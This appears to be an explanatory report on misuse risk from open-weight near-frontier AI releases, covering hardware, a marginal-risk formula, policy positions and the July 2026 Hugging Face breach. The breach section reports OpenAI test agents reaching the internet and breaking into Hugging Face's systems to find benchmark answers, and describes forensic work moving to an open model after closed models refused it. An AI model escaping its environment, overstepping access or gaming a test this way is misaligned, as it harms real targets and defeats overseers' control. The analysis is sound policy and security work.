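# Do open-weight releases of near-frontier AI models create meaningful misuse risk?

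## What an open-weight release is and how its risk is measured

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. In 2026 the strongest such models come from Chinese companies, while the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access to them. The leading open-weight models are near-frontier, meaning they are as capable as the best models were some months earlier. They can write software, search it for security flaws and answer advanced questions in biology, all of which have both ordinary and harmful uses. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether publishing near-frontier models gives attackers abilities they would otherwise lack, and whether defenders gain as much. By October 2026 the disagreement had become a public fight with substantial commercial interests at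 stake, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

### Weights, and who runs them

A language model is a very large calculation. It takes in text as a row of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The values it multiplies by are its weights, which make up nearly all of its parameters. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the predictions. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and they contain everything the model has learned. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the company's *Kimi K3*. They are stored in 96 files totaling 1,561 gigabytes, according to Runpod, a company that rents out AI servers. Anyone who has those files and a program that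 does the arithmetic has the model.

The user of a closed model never holds these files. The user sends text through a website, an app or a programming interface (an API) to the company's machines, which run the model and send back only the answer. A downloaded model runs wherever its holder puts it, and the developer receives none of the text. This accounts for much of the appeal of open weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, lists the benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*: users can keep their data private, adapt the model to a particular task, pay only for computing, and rely on a model that no provider can alter or discontinue. Some safety research also needs the weights.

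Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 through its own service, and Runpod offers it either as a shared service that Runpod manages or on a rented server that the customer controls. On the shared service, Runpod runs the model and could, in principle, monitor or refuse requests. Publishing the weights lets users run the model without such an intermediary.

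"Open-weight" and "open source" mean different things, though they are often used interchangeably. Software is open source if people can read its source code, change it, rebuild the program from it and use the result for any purpose. Weights are closer to the finished program. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv 2026) follows the company in calling K3 open source, and reports that Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure in July 2026. Outsiders would also need the training data to rebuild the model from scratch. This matters little for misuse, because an attacker can use a working model without rebuilding it.

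Licences also differ. SemiAnalysis notes that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, carries the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. Lambda, another server company, lists the same licence for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3 comes under Moonshot's own licence. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai requires any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to go through a security review before offering the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. Such a clause can bind a large cloud company, but it does not constrain an anonymous downloader who already intends to break the law.

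### What the developer gives up

People can use a closed model only through the company that runs it, and most of the company's protections against misuse depend on this. The company can monitor requests for patterns that look like preparation for an attack, and it can ban accounts. It can also run filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for hacking or weapons work and block what they detect. When somebody finds a way around these safeguards, the company can fix them on its own servers, and the fix reaches all users at once. If nothing else works, it can withdraw the model.

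Once the weights are public, the company can do none of this to copies outside its own service. AISI describes this loss of control as permanent, because people can share the files and run them on private machines where no one can monitor them. The released model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

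Releasing a new version of an open-weight model does not remove or change copies of the old one, as two cases from 2026 show. DeepSeek first published V4 Pro as a preview, then replaced it with an official release that was much better at long, many-step tasks. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a setup guide from the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, says the preview weights are still available for reproducing earlier results. They would be just as available if DeepSeek had replaced them because they were dangerous. In the second case, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. Whatever effect this had on K3.1 Pro, it did not change the copies of K3 that people downloaded in July.

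Precautions therefore have to come before publication, and some developers have begun to leave time for them. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 and added two weeks of safety evaluation before releasing the weights, citing the model's cybersecurity abilities. Moonshot AI offered K3.1 Pro as a service in October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by November 4. When a model is offered as a service first, the company can see how people use it and can still change its mind about releasing the weights.

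Most of the evidence on near-frontier releases concerns five models from three Chinese companies.

| Model | Maker | Weights published | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 (preview); August 2026 (official release) | AISI; vLLM |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 16, 2026 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 27, 2026 | Lv |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August 28, 2026 | IT之家 |
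| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Early November 2026 | TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) |

The two dates for DeepSeek V4 Pro are inferences. AISI places the model five months after a closed model from November 2025, and the official release is labelled 0813.

### The hardware it takes

Anyone can download these models, but few people own a machine with enough memory to run them. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts", meaning that its designers divided most of the network into 896 blocks and the model uses only 16 of them for any one piece of text. This greatly reduces the computing needed, but the AI chips must still hold all the blocks in memory at once because the next piece of text may need a different 16.

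For K3 that means a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which together hold 2,304 gigabytes. Eight of the older B200 chips hold 1,536, just short of the model's size, and eight H100s hold 640, by Runpod's figures. Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its weights stored in four bits each and published it in that form, which leaves less room for further compression. A version that outsiders compressed more drastically still takes up 594 gigabytes, many times what a home computer's graphics card can hold. The other models are smaller but still large. GLM-5.2, with about 743 billion parameters, fits on a server with eight H200 chips in its 8-bit version, according to vLLM's *GLM 5.2*, and DeepSeek V4 Pro runs on the same kind of server.

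Users can rent the hardware instead of buying it. Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for a server that can run K3, bills by the second, and estimates that it takes about an hour to go from an empty account to a working model. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the late November rate at $10.85 per B300 chip per hour, or about $87 for eight. A full day of private use therefore costs about $1,700 to $2,100. K3 also runs on older chips. On July 28, the day after Moonshot published the weights, the rental company Hyperstack had it running for $64 an hour on 32 H100s, which the official instructions did not list. TechNode reported that Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own chips, so Nvidia is not the only possible supplier.

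Runpod's setup on a single rented server can handle only a few users at a time and much shorter text than the model's maximum. Runpod says Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving the public. These limits matter to a business with thousands of customers, but much less to a handful of people attacking one company. The cost and effort of running a server probably keep casual users on shared services, where the host can choose to monitor them, but are unlikely to stop a criminal group with money, let alone a state.

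### Marginal risk

Attackers had tools before any of these releases, including search engines, ordinary hacking software, closed models and older open ones. That somebody misused a published model does not show that the publication made anything worse. The usual yardstick is therefore marginal risk: the expected harm in a world with the release, minus the expected harm in a world without it. (Whether it is the right yardstick is itself in dispute.) Expected harm over some period, say a year, is a product of three quantities:

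harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

With N for attempts, p for the chance that an attempt succeeds and D for the average damage, this gives

marginal risk = (N₁ × p₁ × D₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × D₀)

where 1 marks the world with the release and 0 the world without it.

In a hypothetical example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year without the release and 2% succeed, which gives 20 successful attacks. With the release, they make 1,200 attempts, because the model enables people who could not have tried before, and 2.5% succeed, because it also makes existing attackers more capable. That gives 30 successful attacks. If the damage per successful attack is the same in both cases, the release adds the damage of 10 successful attacks. Four of these come from the 200 extra attempts at the old success rate, five from the higher success rate on the original 1,000 attempts, and one from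 the two changes combined. Either change alone could cause harm, and evidence that a release causes one doesn't show that it causes the other.

Defenders can also download the model and use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. If this lowers the attack success rate from 2.5% to about 1.67%, 1,200 attempts produce 20 successes, eliminating the ten extra successful attacks. Defenders can reduce the damage each attack causes as well. Suppose repairs lower the success rate only to 2%, so 24 attacks succeed. If defenders also detect intrusions sooner and cut the damage from each by a sixth, total harm is the same as it would have been without the release. Any further improvement would make the marginal risk negative, meaning the release would reduce total harm.

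Only improvements caused by the release itself can offset its harm in this way. If a defender would have found the same flaws with a closed model, those flaws would be fixed with or without the release. Fixing them still slightly reduces the harm the release adds, because it lowers the success rate in both cases. If both rates in the example were halved, there would be 10 successful attacks without the release and 15 with it, so the release would add five attacks instead of ten.

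Marginal risk also depends on what would have been available without the release, both at the time and later. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 six weeks before Kimi K3 came out, so K3's marginal risk is only what it added to the risk from GLM-5.2. If another developer would have published an equally capable model three months after K3, then K3's release brought the harm forward by three months. In the invented example, it would be responsible for about two and a half extra attacks instead of ten.

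Under this formula, a rare but enormous harm can count as much as frequent small ones. An added 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe as bad as 100,000 ordinary attacks also equals ten ordinary attacks. This is why biological weapons get so much attention in the debate even though hardly anyone tries to make them. Estimates for such rare catastrophes are also the weakest, because nobody can estimate so small a probability from past events.

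### Ability, use and harm

Nobody has measured all the terms of this formula for a real release. What a model can do, what people do with it and what damage follows are separate questions, but people on both sides of the debate tend to treat evidence about one as if it covered all three.

Laboratory tests measure ability. AISI, for example, tests models in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model attacks step by step. The attack starts inside the network, and AISI points out that its ranges have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A high score is good evidence that a model could help an attacker, but it is not p in the formula, the chance of success against a real organisation whose staff may notice the attack. Scores can also understate what an attacker could achieve. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance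 from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, and a determined attacker might take more trouble.

Evidence that attackers use AI models comes from investigations of actual attacks and from developers' reports on the accounts they have banned. This evidence documents some attempts at misuse, but it covers closed models better than open-weight ones, because developers can search their own logs for criminals but have no logs from copies run on private servers. A short list of known attacks with open-weight models could mean that attackers rarely use them, or that investigators rarely find out which model an attacker used.

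An attacker's use of a model doesn't necessarily add to the harm done. The work might have gone just as well without the model, or the attacker may break into a network and find nothing worth stealing. The damage also depends on the victim. One hospital might spend a night restoring files from backups after an attack that would force another to turn patients away for a week.

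## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face and the Chinese model used to investigate it

Hugging Face is a New York company whose website hosts AI models, most of them open-weight, and datasets for training and testing them. In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into the systems that run the site. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. When the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, the providers' safeguards blocked much of the work. The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had published a month earlier. Within days people were citing the case in the argument over open weights, often getting the facts slightly wrong.

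### The attack

The attack began as a test at OpenAI. The company was running two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, and a research prototype for internal use only. OpenAI (2026) later explained that it wanted to learn the upper limit of the models' abilities, so it left out the filters that stop its commercial models from doing high-risk hacking work and set the models to refuse fewer requests. The prototype did most of the hacking, according to OpenAI's later technical report, and the company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

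OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep the agents off the public internet, but on July 8 some of them reached it. They inferred that Hugging Face might host ExploitGym's solutions and searched for them there, using login credentials they found exposed online and security flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between July 11 and July 13, they got into the company's production systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories.

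Several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of the intrusion, but nobody connected them while it was under way, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a detailed summary of the company's later report. A system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for connections between them finally exposed the attack. The security team then cut off the agents' network access, and the last action in the log is from the afternoon of July 13.

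The damage was small for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets related to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. It found no tampering with the public models or with the software it distributes. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' actions failed. She also quoted a Hugging Face engineer, Adrien Carreira, who noticed that whenever the agents sent the cloud provider a destructive command, they used a mode that only simulates the effect. The agents were looking for test answers. A thief or saboteur with the same access could have done far more harm, so this breach is a poor guide to how much damage a future one might cause.

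### An unknown attacker

Hugging Face made the breach public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company knew by then that agents had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model they ran on. It said the model could be either a closed one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one without restrictions.

OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own tests when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. On July 21 OpenAI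 announced that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face had a log of thousands of the attacker's commands but still could not tell which model had produced them. Identifying the model required OpenAI's own records. No developer would have had such records if the attacker had used an open-weight model on a rented server.

### The investigation, step by step

Hugging Face relied mainly on a log to find out what the attacker did, what it took and whether it left anything behind. While stopping the attack, the company's team recovered records from an outside server that the agents had used as a base, and later matched them with the logs of its own systems. The July 16 disclosure reported more than 17,000 events. On July 27 the company published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026). Its summary, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier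 reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters. Almost 7,700 of the actions took place on July 11. At thirty seconds per action, one person would need nearly 150 hours to read the log.

Reading the log would not have been enough, because the agents had split many of their payloads (the code and data they sent) into pieces and encrypted them. The log was also full of misleading material, including long passages of the agents talking to themselves and benchmark code that looked like rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide deep inside a system. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, described this material in a post for the security-training organisation SANS.

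Hugging Face first tried leading closed models through their commercial interfaces. The team had to show the models what it wanted analyzed, so it sent large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, the company wrote, they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The two can be hard to distinguish from the text alone, since both might paste in the same piece of encrypted code and ask what it does.

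The first disclosure did not name the models, but the July 27 report identified them as Claude Opus and Claude Fable, both from the American company Anthropic. According to Forlini, the report says that they "refused a large part of that work", which implies that they did some of it. noze adds that the safeguards did not distinguish between taking an exploit apart to understand it and launching one. The first disclosure referred to "providers" in the plural, but these accounts of the later report name only Anthropic's models, so the case is weak evidence about how other companies' models would have handled the same material.

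The team then switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. It used a four-bit version from Nvidia, which needs only about half the memory of the 8-bit one. Agents built on the model went through the whole log and produced four things:

- a timeline of the attack;
- a list of indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as file names and network addresses, that show whether the same attacker has been on other machines;
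- a map of the credentials that the agents had touched, which the company needed in order to revoke them;
- a separation of the actions that did real damage from those that were decoys.

The July 27 report adds that GLM-5.2 helped to decipher most of the encrypted payloads and to build an interface for browsing the agents' actions. noze reports that decoding the traffic with the attackers' key recovered four times as many secrets (passwords, keys and the like) as a simple search of the logs. The decoding is the easiest of GLM-5.2's results to trust, because a mistake would generally produce gibberish rather than readable commands or working keys.

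Sorting real damage from decoys takes more judgement, and the analysis seems to have left doubts about which was which. According to Lee, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because the team could not distinguish leftover benchmark code from real rootkits. Rebuilding was probably prudent whichever model the company used, but it means that the company did not rely on the model's ability to tell the two apart to keep its systems secure.

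Hugging Face says the analysis took hours, when such work would usually take days. The disclosure came out three days after the attack ended and already contained the main findings, so the first pass must have been fairly quick. The full report took another eleven days. The company did not publish timings for this analysis or for its usual work, and it did not compare GLM-5.2 with other models. Claude might have been just as fast, or faster, if Anthropic's safeguards had not blocked the material.

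The agents had lost their access by the time the log was complete, so faster analysis could not prevent the break-in. It could still limit later damage, because stolen credentials and backdoors keep working until someone finds and disables them.

Running the model in-house had a second benefit: Hugging Face did not have to send another company the credentials for its own systems that were in the log. The company wrote that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials left its environment when it used GLM-5.2. This can only be true of the work done with that model, since the team had already sent attack material to outside providers in requests that those providers blocked. Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure whether that material included any credentials. Keeping the log in-house matters less as the company replaces the credentials, but there is good reason to do it in the first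 hours of an investigation, before the team knows which ones the attacker has taken.

### What GLM-5.2 did not do

Many retellings say the Chinese model stopped the American one. The page title of *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that GLM-5.2 "stops" GPT-5.6 Sol. The *South China Morning Post* ran a similar headline, *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026), using another name for Z.ai. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) also credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the attack. It says Hugging Face turned to the model after OpenAI's announcement, but Hugging Face had described using it on July 16, five days before OpenAI said anything in public.

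The company describes a different role for GLM-5.2. The alert-sorting system found the intrusion, people cut off the attacking agents' access, and GLM-5.2 analysed the log. The order of events supports this. The team recovered part of the log while shutting the attackers out, but the company says its analysis agents worked on the full log, which did not exist until the attack was over. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) also says GLM-5.2 was used in the forensic review, after the security team had contained the intrusion.

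OpenAI's statement may have contributed to the confusion. It says that Hugging Face had begun "containment and forensic reconstruction with their own open-source models" before the two companies' teams connected, which a reader could easily take to mean that the models did both jobs. GLM-5.2 did help with containment in a looser sense, because the team used its list of compromised credentials to determine what to revoke. Hugging Face's disclosure also doesn't identify the language model that sorted the alerts. It may have been an open-weight model, but nothing in the disclosure suggests that it was GLM-5.2.

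The correction matters for misuse risk because a model that could fight off a live attack by a frontier system would be strong evidence that open weights let defenders keep up with attackers. Reading a very long log, decoding its contents and putting events in order is useful but easier, so a model's ability to do it is much weaker evidence that defenders can keep up.

### What follows from the case

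The attacking models were closed, so the breach is not an example of open-weight misuse. It also does not show that criminals can easily misuse commercial closed models, because OpenAI had switched off its safeguards for a test and nobody outside the company bypassed them. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial service would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

The breach is better evidence about the control a developer keeps by not releasing its weights. OpenAI's control was far from perfect. Its staff looked into odd behaviour by ExploitGym agents on June 27 and decided they did not need to stop the run, and the company discovered its part in the Hugging Face break-in a week after the attack ended. By the end of July, though, it had shut down the prototype and locked away its weights. Those steps would have achieved little if the weights had already been openly released.

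Unlike AISI's cyber ranges, Hugging Face was a real target with security staff and working alarms. OpenAI concluded from the incident that the hacking abilities seen in tests carry over to the real world. If so, an open-weight model that reached the same level would give those abilities to anyone who could afford to run it.

However, it would have to match the prototype, which developed the main line of attack and which nobody outside OpenAI could use. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part. One of its agents repeated a technique that others had already worked out and ran code on a single worker, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to reach more sensitive information from there. Other GPT-5.6 agents read small amounts of protected data, in one case with a credential that another agent had shared. The agents also had a great deal of computing power and passed discoveries from one test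 run to the next. An attacker with a near-frontier model and one rented server would have far fewer resources.

Hugging Face first tried closed models, whose safeguards blocked much of the investigation. This is evidence that GLM-5.2 helped a defender in a way that two of the best closed models did not at the time.

It is less clear whether the investigation depended on the release of GLM-5.2, because Hugging Face had other options that nobody has compared with it. An older open-weight model, such as the preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro, might have managed the same analysis. If so, publishing GLM-5.2 a month before the attack added little, even though having some capable open model was valuable. Experienced human analysts can also decode this kind of traffic, though probably more slowly. Vetted access, in which a provider relaxes its safeguards for users it has checked, might also have removed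 the obstacle. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its vetted access scheme after the attack. Lee doubts that asking for an exception during an emergency would work, and recommends testing an open-weight model beforehand. His advice seems sensible, but a company could also arrange vetted access beforehand, and this case cannot show which would have worked better.

Almost everything known about GLM-5.2's performance comes from Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models. The company has not published the model's error rate. More than 50 security chiefs and other experts contributed to the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, but it relies on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's team, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance* (2026). When the July 27 report came out, noze noted that no outside forensic firm had confirmed it. OpenAI's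 technical report has since provided a partial check. OpenAI worked from its own records, had the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings, and described much the same attack. This agreement makes Hugging Face's reconstruction more likely to be broadly right, though the two companies had worked together on it. It does not show how much of the credit belongs to the model and how much to the people using it.

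There is at least one similar report. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, an issue of the AI newsletter The Batch, opens with a letter whose writer says his team recently had an experience like Hugging Face's with closed models. Two anecdotes make it less likely that the refusals were a fluke, but they cannot show how often defenders run into them. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has AI chips and engineers who work with open models every day. A hospital or a small manufacturer would have neither ready right after an attack, and would probably have to hire someone who did.

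GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would work on live attack commands and malicious code without anyone first having to establish who was asking. A criminal could use it in the same way to understand a stolen exploit. Anthropic's safeguards hindered an honest user in this case, and they presumably hinder some dishonest ones. The problem they caused for Hugging Face is known because the company described it, but any attack they prevented would have left no comparable account.

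Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback on to the providers. It advised defenders to choose and test in advance a capable model that they can run themselves. Four days later, its staff published instructions for doing so in *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026).

### Reactions

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further than his company's disclosure in a comment that OpenAI included in its own statement. He said the incident proved that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". According to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026), he complained in August that American laboratories were building in silos while Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face. The case supports him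 on one point, that a defender can suffer when the only capable models belong to someone else. It does not show that the benefit of giving every defender access would outweigh the harm of giving every attacker access, and publishing a model's weights gives access to both.

The state-run Chinese newspaper *Global Times* interviewed experts who said that the episode showed the value of China's open approach to AI and that Western countries had long been biased against Chinese models (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese oepn-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*). On July 20, when the attacker was still unknown, 华 (2026) had already asked in the headline of a Chinese technology article, *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？*, whether only GLM-5.2 could save the day.

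In the United States, the early debate was about safeguards and competition. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote on July 19 that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face had disclaimed a similar conclusion three days earlier. Sacks's argument also does not address the possibility that neither country's models should do some of those tasks for strangers. Others were already debating proposals to restrict Chinese models, and the case gave opponents of restrictions a convenient example.

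In *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, Rich Mogull, an analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, said OpenAI's admission completely reframed an incident that people had been discussing as a mystery attack and a dispute about American safeguards. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had called on OpenAI to disclose far more about what had happened. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under American computer-crime law. He added that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

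## Three positions on releasing near-frontier weights

Some people hold that publishing near-frontier weights creates serious risk. Others hold that it adds little risk, or even lowers it by helping defenders. A third group wants developers to test each model at its most dangerous before deciding whether to publish it. These positions overlap more than the public debate suggests. People who expect serious harm and people who expect most models to pass can both support testing, because it gives developers a way to decide while the facts are in dispute.

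### Release creates serious risk

The case for serious risk runs roughly as follows:

1. Near-frontier models can do much of the work of a cyberattack, and they may come to give similar help with biological or chemical weapons.
2. Publishing the weights gives these abilities to everyone, including people whom no company or government can watch.
3. Whoever holds the weights can remove the model's trained refusals, and the developer's other safeguards do not come with the download.
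4. Nobody can recall the copies, so a developer who misjudges one release cannot correct the mistake.
5. Therefore, publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a serious and lasting risk of misuse.

AISI makes much the same argument in its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models. It concludes that when a model has dangerous capabilities, publishing its weights "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and it counts strong hacking ability among those capabilities. It also calls the benefits of open weights real and describes the task as balancing them against security, without saying that developers should stop publishing weights.

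The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) treats the release of open weights as a proliferation problem, like the spread of weapons. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, examines the growing risk of open models spreading among malicious non-state groups, and why policy has not kept pace. UNIDIR's research project *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* has two case studies, one on the malicious use of language models, especially open ones, and one on the conversion of commercial drones into weapons. UNIDIR cautions that drones and language models do not always spread for the same reasons. A group needs a new drone for every attack but can copy a model's weights for almost nothing. However, the weights cannot damage anything until someone uses them skilfully against a real target.

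In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues. A pre-mortem is an exercise of imagining that a failure has already happened and working backwards to its causes. The paper notes that leading developers and government testers now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern, and asks how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to one. Distributors matter a great deal for open weights because most users get a model from a site that hosts the files or a company that runs it for them.

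The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Falsifiable predictions are rare in this debate, where people on both sides can usually fit any new incident to what they already believed. But none of these predictions has been tested yet, so they don't add evidence that the attack is likely.

Joshua Saxe describes a more specific mechanism in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that until GLM-5.2, attackers who wanted a model that could carry out long tasks on its own had to use a closed one, which risked exposing their methods, goals and targets. That risk seems to have kept many of them from making full use of such models. GLM-5.2 removed the risk because attackers can run it unobserved. If Saxe is right, an open-weight model can increase misuse even when it is weaker than the closed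 models already on sale. However, his evidence that the risk deterred attackers is indirect. He infers it from how little attackers seem to have used the new models, which could also mean that the models did not help them much or that defenders missed the attacks.

Released weights are permanent, but the danger they pose may diminish. A hacking model is dangerous because it can find unrepaired flaws, and it will find fewer as owners update their software. In a few years GLM-5.2 may pose little threat to a well-maintained network, although a hospital that runs old equipment for a decade would remain exposed. Knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous does not lose its value in this way, because people cannot update their bodies like software. The permanence of a release is therefore a stronger reason for caution about biology than about hacking.

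The main objection is that the feared attacks have mostly not happened. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many anticipated threats are based on speculative worst cases rather than demonstrated use. It adds that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt over highly sophisticated tools.

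One reply is that open-weight models already fit most of that description. They are accessible and adaptable by design, and a user of a shared service pays only for the text processed, though reliability is their weak point. Another reply is that the record is too short. The article appeared in May 2026, a month before GLM-5.2, so it could not cover what people would do with models at that level. Criminals who want money may also adopt new tools sooner than terrorists do. These replies weaken the objection but do not supply the missing evidence of harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a paper on making open models safer, starts from the distinct risks of open weights but acknowledges that it is unclear how much risk they add compared with closed models.

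### Release adds little risk, or lowers it

People who defend open release begin with the comparison that the concession leaves open:

1. The right measure of a release is its marginal risk.
2. Attackers already have other tools, including closed models, which they also misuse.
3. Most would-be attackers lack skill, materials or access to a target more than they lack advice.
4. Banks, online platforms, security companies and suppliers of dangerous materials can stop many attacks whichever model the attacker used.
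5. Open weights give defenders models they can run themselves, and let outside researchers find faults that a developer has missed or hidden.
6. Therefore, publishing a near-frontier model adds little risk, and may reduce the total.

The most prominent recent statement of this position is an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on July 24, eight days after Hugging Face disclosed its breach. By August 3 more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers use, and that closed models are not inherently safe, since intruders can breach them, users can misuse them and they can fail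 in ways outsiders cannot detect. In their view, if a few companies hold all the advanced models, each company becomes a single point of failure.

Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and server companies rent those chips out. But OpenAI and Google also signed, although their best models are closed. So did security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose customers would suffer from a wave of new attacks. Anthropic did not sign. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), it had become the industry's clearest public sceptic of open weights at the frontier.

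Some defenders of openness worry more about concentrated power than about security. *Media Monitor* reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers preventing mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. A calculation of misuse risk doesn't include this benefit, so someone could accept that a release would cause some extra cyberattacks and still think it worthwhile.

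AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticises lawmakers for treating safeguards inside the model as a complete solution, when fertiliser sellers and gene-synthesis companies can control the ingredients of weapons and security companies can close vulnerabilities. It also warns that some proposals in the US Congress would make it a crime to upload or even download certain open models. The argument for relying on other defences is strongest where an attacker has to get past somebody who checks, such as a supplier of DNA. It is weaker in hacking, where the attacker can choose a victim that has neglected its defences.

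#### Where the marginal-risk standard came from

The standard owes much to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Its 25 authors, from universities, companies and advocacy groups, wanted to explain why research on the dangers of open foundation models (large models that other people build on) had been so contentious. They proposed six steps that any analysis of a particular misuse should follow and worked through two examples.

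| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people, altered without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and one flaw may be enough | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images |
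| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, defenders' own search tools, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding at this with open models | Users fine-tune open models on one person's face; documented victims |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Hard, though platforms can act against specialised models and images |
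| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools, and better models do not tip the balance | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| Marginal risk in February 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Both columns concern open models whose developers cannot recall them, but the added risk differs because the alternatives and defences differ. Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method's steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong, but that it did not establish on its own that open models had increased the risk.

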